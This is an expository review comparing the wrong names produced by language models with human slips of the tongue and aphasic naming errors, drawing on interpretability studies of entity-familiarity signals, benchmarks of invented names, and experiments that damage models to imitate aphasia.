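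| Question | Normal response | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declines | Activate the known-answer features | Names an apparently random sport, sometimes chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Suppress the known-answer features | Sometimes gives words such as "Underspecified" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Activate the unknown-name features | Not enough to cause a refusal |
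| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Activate the known-answer features | Makes up an answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | Strongly suppress the known-answer features | Eventually declines |

The last case is closest to a near-miss name. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and Haiku credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field by other people. Several known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the refusal, but could not name a paper of his. It then gave a plausible title instead.

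The researchers had to change the features much more than the features normally vary, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also failed to make the model decline the Jordan question, which supports this conclusion. Changes this large may also produce a result through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The study examined only a handful of prompts, so we can't estimate from it how many wrong names arise in this way.

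Lindsey and colleagues think that familiar topics suppress refusal just as familiar people do. If so, a model that recognises "period-luminosity relation" would tend to give a name even if it failed to recall Leavitt's.

### Similar signals in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features of this kind in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. The unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film title "20 Angry Men", so a small change was enough to make a famous name unfamiliar.

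Strengthening this feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Preventing the model from using it made refusals much rarer. The feature also reduced later parts of the model's attention to the entity, which the model normally uses to extract facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the version of the model without assistant training, so assistant training probably gave an existing signal a new use. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

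The signal also controls refusals in a newer model. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models on Polish people and places. Gemma-4-12B was the only one that declined questions without intervention. Moving its activations in one direction at a single layer raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and moving them the other way lowered refusals about unknown ones from 73% to 0%. Qwen3-14B's activations also separated real names from invented ones, but it still answered questions about obscure entities, usually wrongly.

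Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models about famous, obscure and invented athletes. Before the models began to answer, a probe of their activations could separate the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly. Yet in 2,520 answers, the models declined twice and hedged once. Famous names were also easy to separate from obscure real ones, so the activations seem to reflect whether a name is familiar rather than whether the athlete exists.

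Some models do not refuse by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions. When asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, the model confidently named the wrong actor instead of Rod Steiger. It declined none of the 296 questions about facts from before its training ended, and it answered 156 of them wrongly. All 147 refusals were on questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year.

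Kazei found features in Qwen3-1.7B that marked refusals but none that marked invented answers, and concludes that answering is the model's default. The search covered only one set of features, so it could have missed a signal for invented answers. Llama 3.2 3B had similar overall accuracy but declined 97.5% of the later questions that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B declined about a third. Kazei attributes the difference in defaults to post-training, because Llama 3's developers had trained it to decline questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly.

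Kazei's interventions also show that a refusal can depend very little on what the model knows. When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's activations towards refusal, the model began all 30 responses in a test set with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of". But only 30% of the responses were refusals, and in the rest the model went on to give an answer. Writing the opening words for the model had about the same effect.

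### Questions about things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested refusal on a much larger scale, with 62,411 names of things that do not exist. They made technical terms by joining parts of words and substituting the result for half of an existing term. For example, they joined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". For events, places and creative works, they combined common patterns with rarer words, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then searched 3.4 billion documents and removed every name that appeared in any of them.

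Some questions asked whether the thing existed, and others assumed it did, for instance by asking where it took place. A second model judged whether each answer treated the thing as real. The table shows how often four models' answers did so for events, places and works.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
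| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

GPT-OSS rarely said that an invented event existed, but it usually gave a location when asked where the event took place. It could apparently recognize that the event was unfamiliar, but did not use that recognition when the wording of the question implied that the event was real. Llama seldom answered questions about invented names, but this is less impressive given that the models that declined most often on invented names also tended to decline more often on real ones.

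Models treated invented names much like rare real ones. Across models and types of question, refusal rates for invented names correlated at 0.78 with those for rare names, compared with 0.31 for common names. This again suggests that models respond to how familiar a name is rather than whether it exists. Names that looked more plausible were also somewhat more likely to get an answer. An obscure real name may be especially risky if it is just familiar enough to keep the model from refusing. *HalluHard* (2026) suggests that such names often leave some traces in the training text, while invented ones typically leave no consistent trace.

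Whether a model makes up an answer depends on the kind of fact requested as well as on familiarity. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models with questions about invented subjects, covering 15 kinds of fact. The models made up answers more often for kinds of fact where a linear formula could approximately turn the activations for a subject into those for the answer. The correlation was between 0.58 and 0.84. This may be because such a formula produces a plausible answer for any subject, including one the model has never encountered.

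Jung and Gonen removed people's names for privacy, so their rates don't show how often models accept invented people. The invented name was also always in the question. A model that answers the Leavitt question with "Margaret Ellsworth" makes a different mistake, because the question is about something real and the model invents the name itself.

### Checking the question or checking the answer

Levelt's theory of speech includes a monitor that checks a word before the speaker says it. The familiarity signals in language models respond to something other than the planned word, so they should prevent different errors than the monitor does.

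| | Proposed human monitor | Familiarity signals in models |
|---|---|---|
| What the check responds to | The word the speaker is about to say | The name or topic in the question |
| An error it could stop | Saying "doard" | Naming a sport for Michael Batkin |
| Effect on "Margaret Ellsworth" as an answer to the Leavitt question | Could stop it if the speaker noticed that the name was wrong | Would not stop it if the model recognised the topic |

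People at least check the answer itself, although their check may be weak for invented surnames such as "Dreaner". None of the mechanisms described above checks whether the name a model is about to write belongs to anyone. The experiments may have missed such a mechanism, because most of them put the name in the question and tested whether the model would answer.

While a model is writing an invented name, its internal activations contain some information that the name is unsupported. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect unsupported names, dates and citations in long answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe caught 72% of the unsupported ones while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. Probes trained on one model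 worked almost as well on text from other models, so they may be detecting that a passage looks doubtful rather than that the model failed to recall something.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe as an artificial monitor, stopping an answer when the probe's score became too high. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing errors substantially meant losing about half of the correct answers. Such a monitor is also less suited to catching "Annie Jump Cannon" than "Margaret Ellsworth", because Cannon was a real astronomer and the error is connecting her with Leavitt's discovery.

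If models do not check the names they produce, a blend such as "Henrietta Cannon" should appear as often as its token probabilities imply. Real names would still be more common than invented ones, because models have seen their tokens together more often, but belonging to a real person should give a name no further advantage.

Whether a model refuses should also depend more on the question than on how good a name it would otherwise give. Refusals should be more common when the question asks who discovered an obscure effect than when it asks who discovered a famous one, even if the model can't recall either person. If a model invents an astronomer when asked the Leavitt question, it may well deny that she existed when asked about her separately, because her name would then be in the question. That test would need real but obscure astronomers for comparison, since a model might deny that they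 existed too.

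## Do the human categories fit the models' errors?

Psychologists use the categories of slips both to describe errors and to explain them. For example, a "semantic substitution" is a wrong word related in meaning to the right one, but the term also suggests that the speaker went wrong in lexical selection. The descriptions are easy to apply to language models, but the explanations are harder to apply because a model can produce the same wrong name through a different process.

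| Human category | Counterpart in a model | Observed? | Step that could cause it | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic substitution | Annie Jump Cannon for Henrietta Leavitt | Yes | Adding up the support for each candidate as the answer begins | Good |
| Form-based substitution | A real person with a similar name but no link to the question | A few cases | Continuing from a correct first token with the wrong ending | Poor |
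| Mixed error | *Physical Review A* for *Physical Review Letters* | Yes, but perhaps only by chance | Choosing by meaning among candidates that happen to look alike | Uncertain |
| Blend | Henrietta Cannon | Yes, in references that combine real papers | Choosing the surname separately from the first name | Good as a description |
| Nonword error | Henrietta Levitt or Margaret Ellsworth | Yes, especially in package names | Choosing a wrong token within a name, or writing a name without recalling one | Partial |
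| Exchange | Crediting Cannon with Leavitt's work and Leavitt with Cannon's | Only half of it: models can pick a neighbouring item from a list | Binding each name to its facts | Poor |
| Perseveration | An earlier name returns in place of the right one | Mainly as whole sentences that damaged models repeat | Copying from earlier text | Partial |

Even the descriptions are less certain for names than for ordinary nouns, which can be checked in a dictionary. Whether a name counts as a real word depends on whether the investigator looks up the surname or the full name. "Levitt" is a real surname, so it counts as a form-based substitution if the model gives only a surname. "Henrietta Levitt" belongs to no known astronomer, so it counts as a nonword error. "Henrietta Cannon" is both a blend and a nonword error.

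### Tokens instead of sounds

The fit is worst for errors that depend on sound. In their comparison of a damaged model with aphasic patients, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues say that form encoding requires a speaker to retrieve a word's individual sounds and fit them into syllables with the right stress, while similar-sounding words compete with the target. A tokenizer only splits text into pieces according to how often they occur, so two words that sound alike may have no token in common.

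English spelling follows pronunciation fairly closely, so tokens might still capture sound indirectly. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues consider this overlap too small to matter. For the words in their test, similarity in tokens was almost unrelated to similarity in sound. But this result describes only the tokenizer. The network that uses the tokens must have learned something about pronunciation, because language models can write rhyming verse. It is unclear whether this knowledge affects their choice of word when the task has nothing to do with sound.

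Tokens also differ from sounds in size. A human sound error usually changes one consonant or vowel, and consonants replace consonants. Tokens such as "av" and "itt" contain both vowels and consonants, so this rule can't apply to them, and one wrong token can change several letters or a whole surname.

Exchanges fit poorly for another reason. A speaker who says "teep a cape" has both words ready before starting, and the two sounds trade places in the plan. A model writes one token at a time and can't change a token it has written. It may have worked out a later name in advance, so that name could still appear too early, but this wouldn't explain why the earlier name then appears in the later one's place. Suppose a model writes that Cannon discovered the period-luminosity relation, and then has to name the astronomer who classified stars by their spectra. "Cannon" would be right, but it is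 already in the text, so the model may write "Leavitt" rather than repeat it. The sentence would look like an exchange even though the names hadn't traded places in a plan.

Perseveration is easier to imagine, because attention can copy anything that the model has already read or written.

### A model damaged until it misnames pictures

The most thorough attempt to apply the clinical categories is *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers damaged LLaVA 1.6, which combines an image encoder with a language model of 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. They showed it the 175 pictures of the Philadelphia Naming Test, which clinicians use with people who have aphasia, and asked for a one-word answer. The intact model named 158 correctly, and the researchers used only those pictures to compare the damaged model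 with patients.

They left the image encoder alone and damaged one layer of the language model at a time. In a chosen share of the layer's 5,120 units, each weight w became

w × (1 + ε),

where ε is a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The researchers varied the layer, the share of units (10% to 100%) and σ (1.1 to 2.0). This gave 4,000 settings, and they tried each with 50 sets of random numbers. The damage to the chosen units was severe. Even at the lowest σ, about 18% of the affected weights change sign, and at the highest about 31% do.

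A classifier sorted the responses into seven types. The table compares the average for 278 patients with the average over all 37 million responses from the damaged model.

| Response | Example from the damaged model | Patients | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | | 47.3% | 39.9% |
| Semantic substitution | "corn" for peas | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| Form-based substitution | "pair" for pear | 11.6% | 2.1% |
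| Mixed error | "pencil" for pen | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Unrelated word | "ideas" for tractor | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| Nonword error | "sassd" for tractor | 8.0% | 21.1% |
| No response | | 21.9% | 27.2% |

The model's averages depend on which levels of damage the researchers chose, and they include pictures the intact model had misnamed, so small differences mean little. The shortage of form-based substitutions is more informative because it persisted at every setting the researchers examined in detail. When they damaged half the units in a layer, these errors made up at most about 8% of responses, compared with an average of 38% in patients who mainly made such errors.

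The seven types do not include blends, exchanges or perseverations. A one-word answer can't contain an exchange of two words, and a blend would count as a nonword error. The researchers' example of a nonword error is "flitterfly" for butterfly, which another investigator might well call a blend.

### How close was the match to individual patients?

Yang, Guan and colleagues then searched for a setting that reproduced each patient's mix of responses. A category matched if the model's count differed from the patient's by no more than a tolerance based on how much people's scores vary between two tests. The best setting matched at least six of the seven categories for 97.8% of patients, and all seven for 79.5%.

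The tolerance was loose for some categories. For nonwords it was about 23 responses out of 175, while the average patient produced 14, so a model that never produced a nonword would count as matching the average patient on this category.

The search was also very large. If only one setting in 1,000 happened to match a particular patient, a search through 4,000 independent settings would find a match 98% of the time. The researchers could also choose the most favourable of the 50 sets of random numbers. When they took the median result at each patient's best setting instead, the share of patients who matched on at least six categories fell from 97.8% to 55.8%.

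In their main control, the researchers limited the search to five randomly chosen settings, which matched 34.9% of patients on at least six categories. Five synthetic profiles generated from statistics of the model's output matched 25.8%. The researchers attribute the difference to how different errors occur together in the model. However, they describe the synthetic profiles as ignoring correlations between the categories in the main text, but as preserving them in the supplement. If the supplement is right, the correlations can't explain the difference. When a match required only five categories, the synthetic profiles did as well as the real ones.

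The kind of damage mattered too. In earlier tests with 81 patients, adding noise to units matched 81% of the patients on at least six categories, compared with 56% and 54% for two methods that silenced the chosen units completely. The choice of units made little difference. Restricting the noise to units especially active during picture naming gave almost the same result as choosing from all units (58.3% and 59.4% of patients).

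Yang, Guan and colleagues claim a match between outputs, not between mechanisms. In their results, one patient's responses matched those of a model with light damage to 10% of layer 10, and also those of a model with stronger damage to 30% of layer 34. Because such different damage can produce the same profile, a match doesn't reveal which part of the model corresponds to the patient's injury.

### Dell's simulation of aphasia

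In 1997, Dell and colleagues simulated aphasia with a small network of meanings, words and sounds like the one described earlier. According to *Unification of behavioural, computational and neural accounts of word production errors*, the number s in this model sets the strength of the connections between meanings and words, and the number p sets the strength of those between words and sounds. Lowering s mainly produces wrong words, and lowering p mainly produces nonwords.

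The invented network with "cat" and "dog" shows how lowering s has this effect. Without feedback, "cat" had an activation of 7.50 and "dog" 2.25, a lead of 5.25. If the connections from meanings to words weaken from 0.1 to 0.02, every word's activation falls to a fifth and the lead shrinks to 1.05. With the same noise as before, "dog" would overtake "cat" in about 30% of attempts instead of 0.4%. A word with no related meaning, which starts at zero, would overtake "cat" in about 23%. Weak connections therefore produce semantic substitutions first, and then unrelated words as well.

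Each number in Dell's model corresponds to a step in producing a word, so a good fit suggests which step a patient has trouble with. The layer, share of units and σ in LLaVA don't correspond to steps like these. But Dell and his colleagues built the two steps into their network, so its success is weak evidence that the steps exist. Nobody designed LLaVA to model human speech, and it chooses among about 32,000 tokens, while networks like Dell's typically contain 30 to 40 words.

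LLaVA can also fail to respond, which Dell's network can't do. Researchers who fit the network to patients therefore have to redistribute silences and descriptions over the other errors in proportion to how often each occurs, as in *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits*. A patient with 50% correct answers, 10% semantic substitutions, 10% nonwords and 30% silences would count as making 25% semantic substitutions and 25% nonwords.

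### Do patients and the model fail on the same pictures?

In a follow-up with 88 patients, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues compared the errors picture by picture instead of matching totals. They predicted that LLaVA would resemble patients in errors of word choice but not of sound, because it has no form encoding.

Correlations between 0.32 and 0.50 supported a resemblance for six of the eight response types. The correlation was only 0.11 for form-based substitutions and 0.08 for nonwords that did not resemble the target. The researchers see this as independent evidence that people choose words and assemble sounds in separate steps.

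Several details weaken that conclusion. The group already knew from its earlier work that the model made few form-based substitutions, so part of the prediction was already likely to hold. Nonwords that resembled the target correlated at 0.35, although theories of speech attribute them to form encoding. The researchers had made no prediction about this type, but the result doesn't fit the boundary they wanted to find. Rare words such as "stethoscope" may also be hard for both patients and models, which would produce correlations without a shared mechanism.

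The most direct comparison of error types went against the analogy. Leaving aside failures to respond, the patients' most common type of error on a picture was never the same as the model's. Many of the same pictures were difficult for both patients and the model. With longer words, this agreement on difficulty became stronger, but the mix of errors became less similar.

The classifier's labels for form-based substitutions were also unreliable. When Yang, Guan and colleagues rescored the 37 million responses by stricter rules, only 63% of those given this label were real words that sounded like the target. If the follow-up's labels were equally unreliable, this alone would have lowered the correlation.

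The rescoring also casts doubt on the idea that the model has no information about sound. Nonwords that shared sounds with the target made up about 8% of all responses, although only about a third of these nonwords kept at least half of the target's sounds. Yang, Guan and colleagues conclude that the damaged model retains part of a word's form but can't use it to find a similar-sounding real word. The follow-up instead describes the model as having no form encoding. Both accounts explain the shortage of form-based substitutions, but only the first explains the partly correct nonwords.

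Mixed errors seem to be semantic substitutions that sound like the target by accident. Of those that passed the test for similar sound, 99.6% passed because they shared a single sound with the target at the beginning or end of the word. Words with related meanings often share one sound by chance, so these errors are not evidence that the models have anything like the feedback in Dell's network.

### Damage to models that write text

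Text-only models seem less like patients. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set weights to zero in five models with about a billion parameters each. They scored the output with the test from *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025), which is adapted from a clinical test because the usual clinical tests rely on behaviour that text-only models don't have. For comparison, they also scored 6,000 samples of human speech, five-sixths of them from people with aphasia.

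Every symptom studied appeared in the models' texts, but in very different proportions from the human samples. Signs of word-finding difficulty appeared in 22.2% of the human samples and only 0.3% of the models' texts. Repetition loops appeared in 10.9% of the human samples and 43.4% of the models' texts. One damaged model described a picture by writing "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over.

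These loops are a poor match for perseveration in human slips. A speaker who says "gave the goy" puts an earlier sound where another belongs, whereas a looping model repeats a complete and correct sentence. Greedy decoding, which the researchers used for most tests, also encourages loops. The near absence of word-finding difficulty may reflect how models write, since a model that fails to retrieve a word continues with another token, where a person may pause or start again.

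In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers searched for damage that would imitate aphasia. They removed attention heads from 11 models until a classifier judged that each model's retelling of Cinderella, or its instructions for making a sandwich, resembled a patient's speech. Their targets were Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and fragmentary; Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense; and aphasia of any kind.

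The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases. Without 101 of its heads, Llama-2-13B-chat produced "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." instead of the story, though it still confirmed that it knew Cinderella. But the two kinds of aphasia involved many of the same heads. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke sets shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set.

When the damaged models answered other prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the targeted kind of aphasia, although the models' language was worse in general. The search had found heads whose removal made one answer look like Broca's aphasia, rather than heads responsible for grammar. The best settings for LLaVA may have the same weakness, because Yang, Guan and colleagues used the same pictures to choose them and to measure their success.

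The researchers also changed the models' activations without removing anything. They recorded the average difference between a model's activations on patients' speech and on healthy speech, then added this difference to the activations while the model wrote. This carried over to new prompts much better. At least one of two experts recognised the intended kind of aphasia in about 64% of the answers that weren't gibberish. But the model may only have been imitating the speech it had read, which wouldn't require any impairment.

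### What damage reveals about intact models

Ordinary wrong names come from undamaged models. In Dell's theory of human speech, healthy speakers' slips and patients' errors both arise when a competitor overtakes the target, and damage makes this happen more often. If language models work similarly, a name that an intact model has learned only weakly should behave like a familiar name in a mildly damaged one. In both cases, the target has a smaller lead, so a competitor with a related meaning can overtake it.

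The results from LLaVA fit this idea for semantic substitutions. As damage to its last ten layers increased, correct answers gave way first to semantic substitutions and then to nonwords. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues measured how evenly the model spread probability over its vocabulary, where 1 means every token is equally likely. The average was 0.27 for correct answers, 0.39 for semantic substitutions and 0.83 for nonwords unlike the target. So the damaged model still clearly favored some tokens when it wrote "corn" for peas, as an intact model might when it writes "Cannon" for Leavitt.

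The idea fits invented names much less well. When the damaged model produced a nonword like "sassd", almost nothing favoured one token over another. An invented name like "Margaret Ellsworth", by contrast, is a well-formed English name that suits the period and the place. A model that writes it has followed familiar patterns successfully and is wrong only about the person.

Ordinary errors also differ because an intact model may never have learned the name it fails to give. Researchers mostly think that people with aphasia still have the missing words stored but can't retrieve them, according to *Lexical retrieval in fluent and nonfluent aphasia*. In the matching experiment, LLaVA had likewise named every picture correctly before it was damaged, so its errors were closer to slips than many of an intact model's errors are.

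However, Yang, Guan and colleagues excluded the 17 pictures that the intact model got wrong, and with them the only ordinary errors in their experiment. They suggest studying these failures in future. Some may have little to do with words. For example, LLaVA almost never identified a picture of slippers, which the follow-up attributes to the picture being ambiguous.

Damage can also put a model into states that never occurred in training. Roll and colleagues therefore treat their experiments as a stress test rather than a way to discover what each component normally does. Larger models can compensate for some damage. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing a component from a single layer caused no symptoms that the researchers could detect. So a component may contribute to naming in an intact model even if removing it causes no naming errors.

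### Can a system without intentions slip?

Psychologists usually define a slip as a departure from what the speaker meant to say. On that definition, a system that doesn't mean to say anything can't slip, however closely its errors resemble human ones.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, use human slips to answer a different question, which is whether a chatbot's sentences have meaning. They begin with three claims that can't all be true:

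1. What chatbots write has meaning.
2. Words have meaning only if whoever produces them intends to communicate.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Some sceptics deny the first claim, and some philosophers deny the third. Stone and Stojnić think the third is probably true, because developers train chatbots to produce text that people rate highly, not to convey any particular message. They instead reject the second claim, partly because of slips.

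Suppose a speaker wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but accidentally says "rats". The sentence is false, not meaningless, and in a trivia contest the speaker would lose the point. So intending to say a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for saying it with its usual meaning.

Stone and Stojnić argue that lexical selection determines which word someone has produced. The speaker said "rats" because that was the entry selected from the mental lexicon, and the entry has its meaning because of a history of use going back to the word's origin. They think language models do something similar. A model learns from text to represent "racket" differently when it means sports equipment and when it means noise, and these representations affect what it writes.

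If they are right, a model that answers "Cannon" has produced the astronomer's name and made a false statement, but it has not necessarily slipped. The example of the cats was a slip because the selected word differed from the intended one. A model without intentions may still select a word, but so far nothing has been identified that the word could differ from.

One reply is that a slip needs only an internal target. This would be a state inside the model that stands for Leavitt, normally causes the model to write her name, and is active even when the model writes "Cannon" instead. Dell's theory requires no more than this, since the intended word in his network is the one whose features of meaning are activated at the start.

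It is hard to identify the target without assuming that the model has learned the correct answer. In Dell's network, the researcher chooses which meaning to activate. A question about the period-luminosity relation also singles out Leavitt, but it does so even if the model has never learned about her. If we always counted the correct answer as the target, every wrong answer would be a slip, including those that come from ignorance.

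Treating the model's most probable name as the target creates the opposite problem, because the model would then rarely slip under greedy decoding, though it still could under sampling. If the first token is "Henrietta" with a probability of 0.9 and "Annie" with 0.1, about one answer in ten would begin with "Annie", even though the right name was far more probable. This resembles a slip caused by random noise in Dell's network. But the error would arise in the program that draws the token, so it would reveal little about how the network recalls names.

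We would learn more from a slip in which the target name was active earlier in the computation and then lost its influence. Experiments with common objects have found weak traces of names that a model failed to produce, but they have not clearly shown this pattern for people's names.

Even if researchers found an internal target that the model's output departed from, some people would still refuse to call the error a slip. A printer that receives "Leavitt" and prints "Levitt" also departs from an internal target, but people wouldn't call that a slip of the tongue. "Slip" here therefore means only that the output differs from an internal target, which doesn't require a mind. This is enough for inferring a system's steps from its errors, because the inference depends on how the output differs from the target, whether or not anyone meant to say it.

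## What would count as evidence for or against the comparison?

A wrong name is a slip only if the speaker knew the right one. In *Linking speech errors and generative phonological theory*, Goldrick gives the example of a speaker who says "Chomsky and Challe" while knowing that the second linguist's name is Halle. Of the four main explanations for a language model's wrong name, only two involve a slip. Evidence for the comparison with human speech has to rule out the other two.

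### Four accounts and their predictions

In a form error, the model selects the right person but writes the name wrongly, as in "Henrietta Levitt". In competition, the model has learned that Leavitt made the discovery but selects another candidate, such as Cannon. In composition, the model has stored no name for the discovery and produces a plausible one, which could be "Margaret Ellsworth" or a good guess like "Cannon". In a learned error, the model learned the wrong name in training and reproduces it accurately.

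| | Form error | Competition | Composition | Learned error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the target | Close in form | Close in meaning | Only what the question allows a guesser to infer | Whatever resemblance the original mistake had |
| Stability across samples | The start stays the same and the ending varies | A few names recur, sometimes including the right one | Names vary, unless there are few plausible candidates | The same wrong name recurs |
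| Effect of giving the first token | Small, because the model already starts correctly | Often brings out the right name | Helps only as much as it would help a guess | Small, unless the model also learned the right name |
| Effect of name frequency | Rare spellings turn into common ones | Common names replace rarer ones | Most errors concern people who are rare in the training data | Errors follow the frequency of the mistaken claim |
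| Signals before the first token | The right person | The right person and a rival | The field, period or nationality, but no particular person | The wrong person, as clearly as in a correct answer |

A model can make all four kinds of error, so for any collection of wrong names the question is how many each account explains.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) uses token probabilities to separate errors that look like competition between names from those that look like errors of form. It examines wrong answers to questions that the model had at least a 0.2 probability of answering correctly. Some begin with a competing name, as when the answer is Saint Petersburg and the model writes "Mos" and continues to "Moscow". Others begin with a correct token and go wrong later. These two kinds make up a larger share of errors in larger models.

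Still, the threshold doesn't exclude composition. If a model's information only narrows the discoverer to five equally likely women at Harvard, it gives Leavitt a probability of exactly 0.2. The right name can also rank below a wrong one because its probability is split among several openings, as in the earlier example where "Annie" beat "Henrietta" and "Leavitt". A measure of competition should therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of writing each name.

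The stability of an error is also weaker evidence than it seems. The model that answered "isolationism" 21 times produced the right word as soon as it had the first letter. People's slips can be stable too. The repeated naming errors that Brédart and Dardenne collected had lasted 5.5 years on average, and most were still occurring.

In the same survey, people had known the person whose name they said by mistake for 12.8 years on average and the person they meant for 9.9, although they met the two about equally often. If models behave similarly, names they learned early should replace names they learned late, even when both appear equally often in training. In 54% of the human cases, however, the speaker made the reverse error just as often, even though an advantage for names learned early might lead us to expect errors mostly in one direction.

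### A test for mixed errors

In human speech, mixed errors such as confusing "lobster" with "oyster" are more common than a chance estimate predicts, as Schriefers, Meyer and Levelt (1990) acknowledge. Researchers could run the same test on models. Suppose that a model gives 300 wrong surnames, all belonging to people in the right field, and that 42 of them share their initial with the target. As with human slips, the researchers shuffle the targets to find out how many would match by chance. If 8% of the shuffled pairs match on average, then

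expected matches = 300 × 0.08 = 24

standard deviation = √(300 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 4.7

excess = (42 − 24) / 4.7 ≈ 3.8 standard deviations.

Random pairing would produce 42 or more matches less than once in 1,000 attempts.

Shuffling is necessary because some initials are much more common than others. If the researchers assumed that all 26 letters were equally likely, they would expect only 11.5 matches and would overstate the excess as 9.1 standard deviations. The chance rate also depends on which part of the name they compare. In the survey by Griffin and Wangerman, 12% of respondents shared the first sound of their name with a sibling and 16% shared the last. Their agreement statistics imply that random pairing would have given about 6.5% for the first sound and 14% for the last.

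Siblings' names match more often than chance because some parents choose them to match. Names within a scientific field can also be alike because colleagues often come from the same country. A simple shuffle pairs Korean footballers with Norwegian skiers, so it underestimates the chance rate. The researchers should shuffle only among people of the same field, period, nationality and gender. If that raised the chance rate to 11%, they would expect 33 matches, and the excess would shrink to 1.7 standard deviations, which is weak evidence.

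Repeated errors also weaken the evidence. If the 300 wrong names are 100 pairs that each occur three times, the standard deviation rises to 8.1 and the original excess falls to 2.2 standard deviations.

Letters and tokens need separate tests because a model writes tokens. Names that start with the same token also share an initial, so an effect of tokens can look like an effect of letters. The 42 matches might divide like this:

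| Resemblance between wrong name and target | Expected after shuffling | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Same first token | 9 | 27 |
| Same initial but different first tokens | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 24 | 42 |

Tokenization alone could produce the whole excess of mixed errors. If a tokenizer starts both "Leavitt" and "Lemaître" with "Le", a model could write "Le" for Leavitt and then continue with the name of Georges Lemaître, a real cosmologist. The answer would count as a mixed error, but the model would have started correctly and gone wrong only after writing "Le". The spelling of the two names would not have influenced its choice of person before it started the name. In Dell's theory of speech, feedback from sounds does influence that earlier choice.

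An excess in the second row would be more interesting. If a model often wrote "Lowell" for "Leavitt" even though the names started with different tokens, something it had learned about letters or sounds would be affecting its choice. Pairs such as Kepler and Cannon, which share a first sound but not a first letter, could show whether letters or sounds mattered.

### Finding out what a model could have stored

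Researchers can search a model's training text to check whether the model could have learned the right name. *HALoGEN* (2025) sorts errors by whether the training text contains the right fact, the wrong one or neither.

The results depended on the topic. For one model, about 72% of the invented package names appeared in training corpora, which is consistent with learned errors. When models made up meetings between historical figures, the two names rarely occurred in the same document, which is consistent with composition. When Llama models gave the wrong educational background for someone, the correct one often appeared in the training text, so form errors and competition were at least possible.

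These searches show what text was available, but a model may not learn everything in its training data. Of the eight models in the package test, only OLMo has public training data, so for the others the researchers had to search text that may differ from what the models were trained on. Finding a package name in the text also doesn't show that anyone presented it as a package, since it might be a correct import name.

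*OLMoTrace* (2025) solves the problem of undisclosed data for the OLMo models. It searches all of a model's training text, about 3.2 billion documents for the largest model, for passages that appear in the model's answer, and displays the documents that contain them. Finding "Levitt" alone would mean little because many people have that surname, but a document that credits "Henrietta Levitt" with the period-luminosity relation would be good evidence that the model learned the error from its training text. Not finding such a document would be weaker evidence against this explanation, because a document can make the same claim in different words.

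A model can even associate a discovery with someone whom no document connects with it. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, added facts about invented things to the training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. All the names and properties were made-up words, so the researchers knew exactly which combinations the models had seen. Things in the same category shared some properties. The researchers then taught the models a new property of one thing and measured how likely they were to ascribe it to its neighbour:

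advantage = log P(new property | neighbour) − average log P(distant things' properties | neighbour).

The advantage was positive, meaning that a property spread more readily within a category than between categories, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties. Similarly, learning about Leavitt's discovery might make a model slightly more likely to credit Cannon with it. A search of the training text would find no basis for the error, which would suggest composition even though the model had learned the right name and produced a competing one.

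Sobotka et al. also found that larger models spread properties less when they trained on the same amount of new text. If this spreading causes models to confuse colleagues with one another, larger models should do so less often after the same training.

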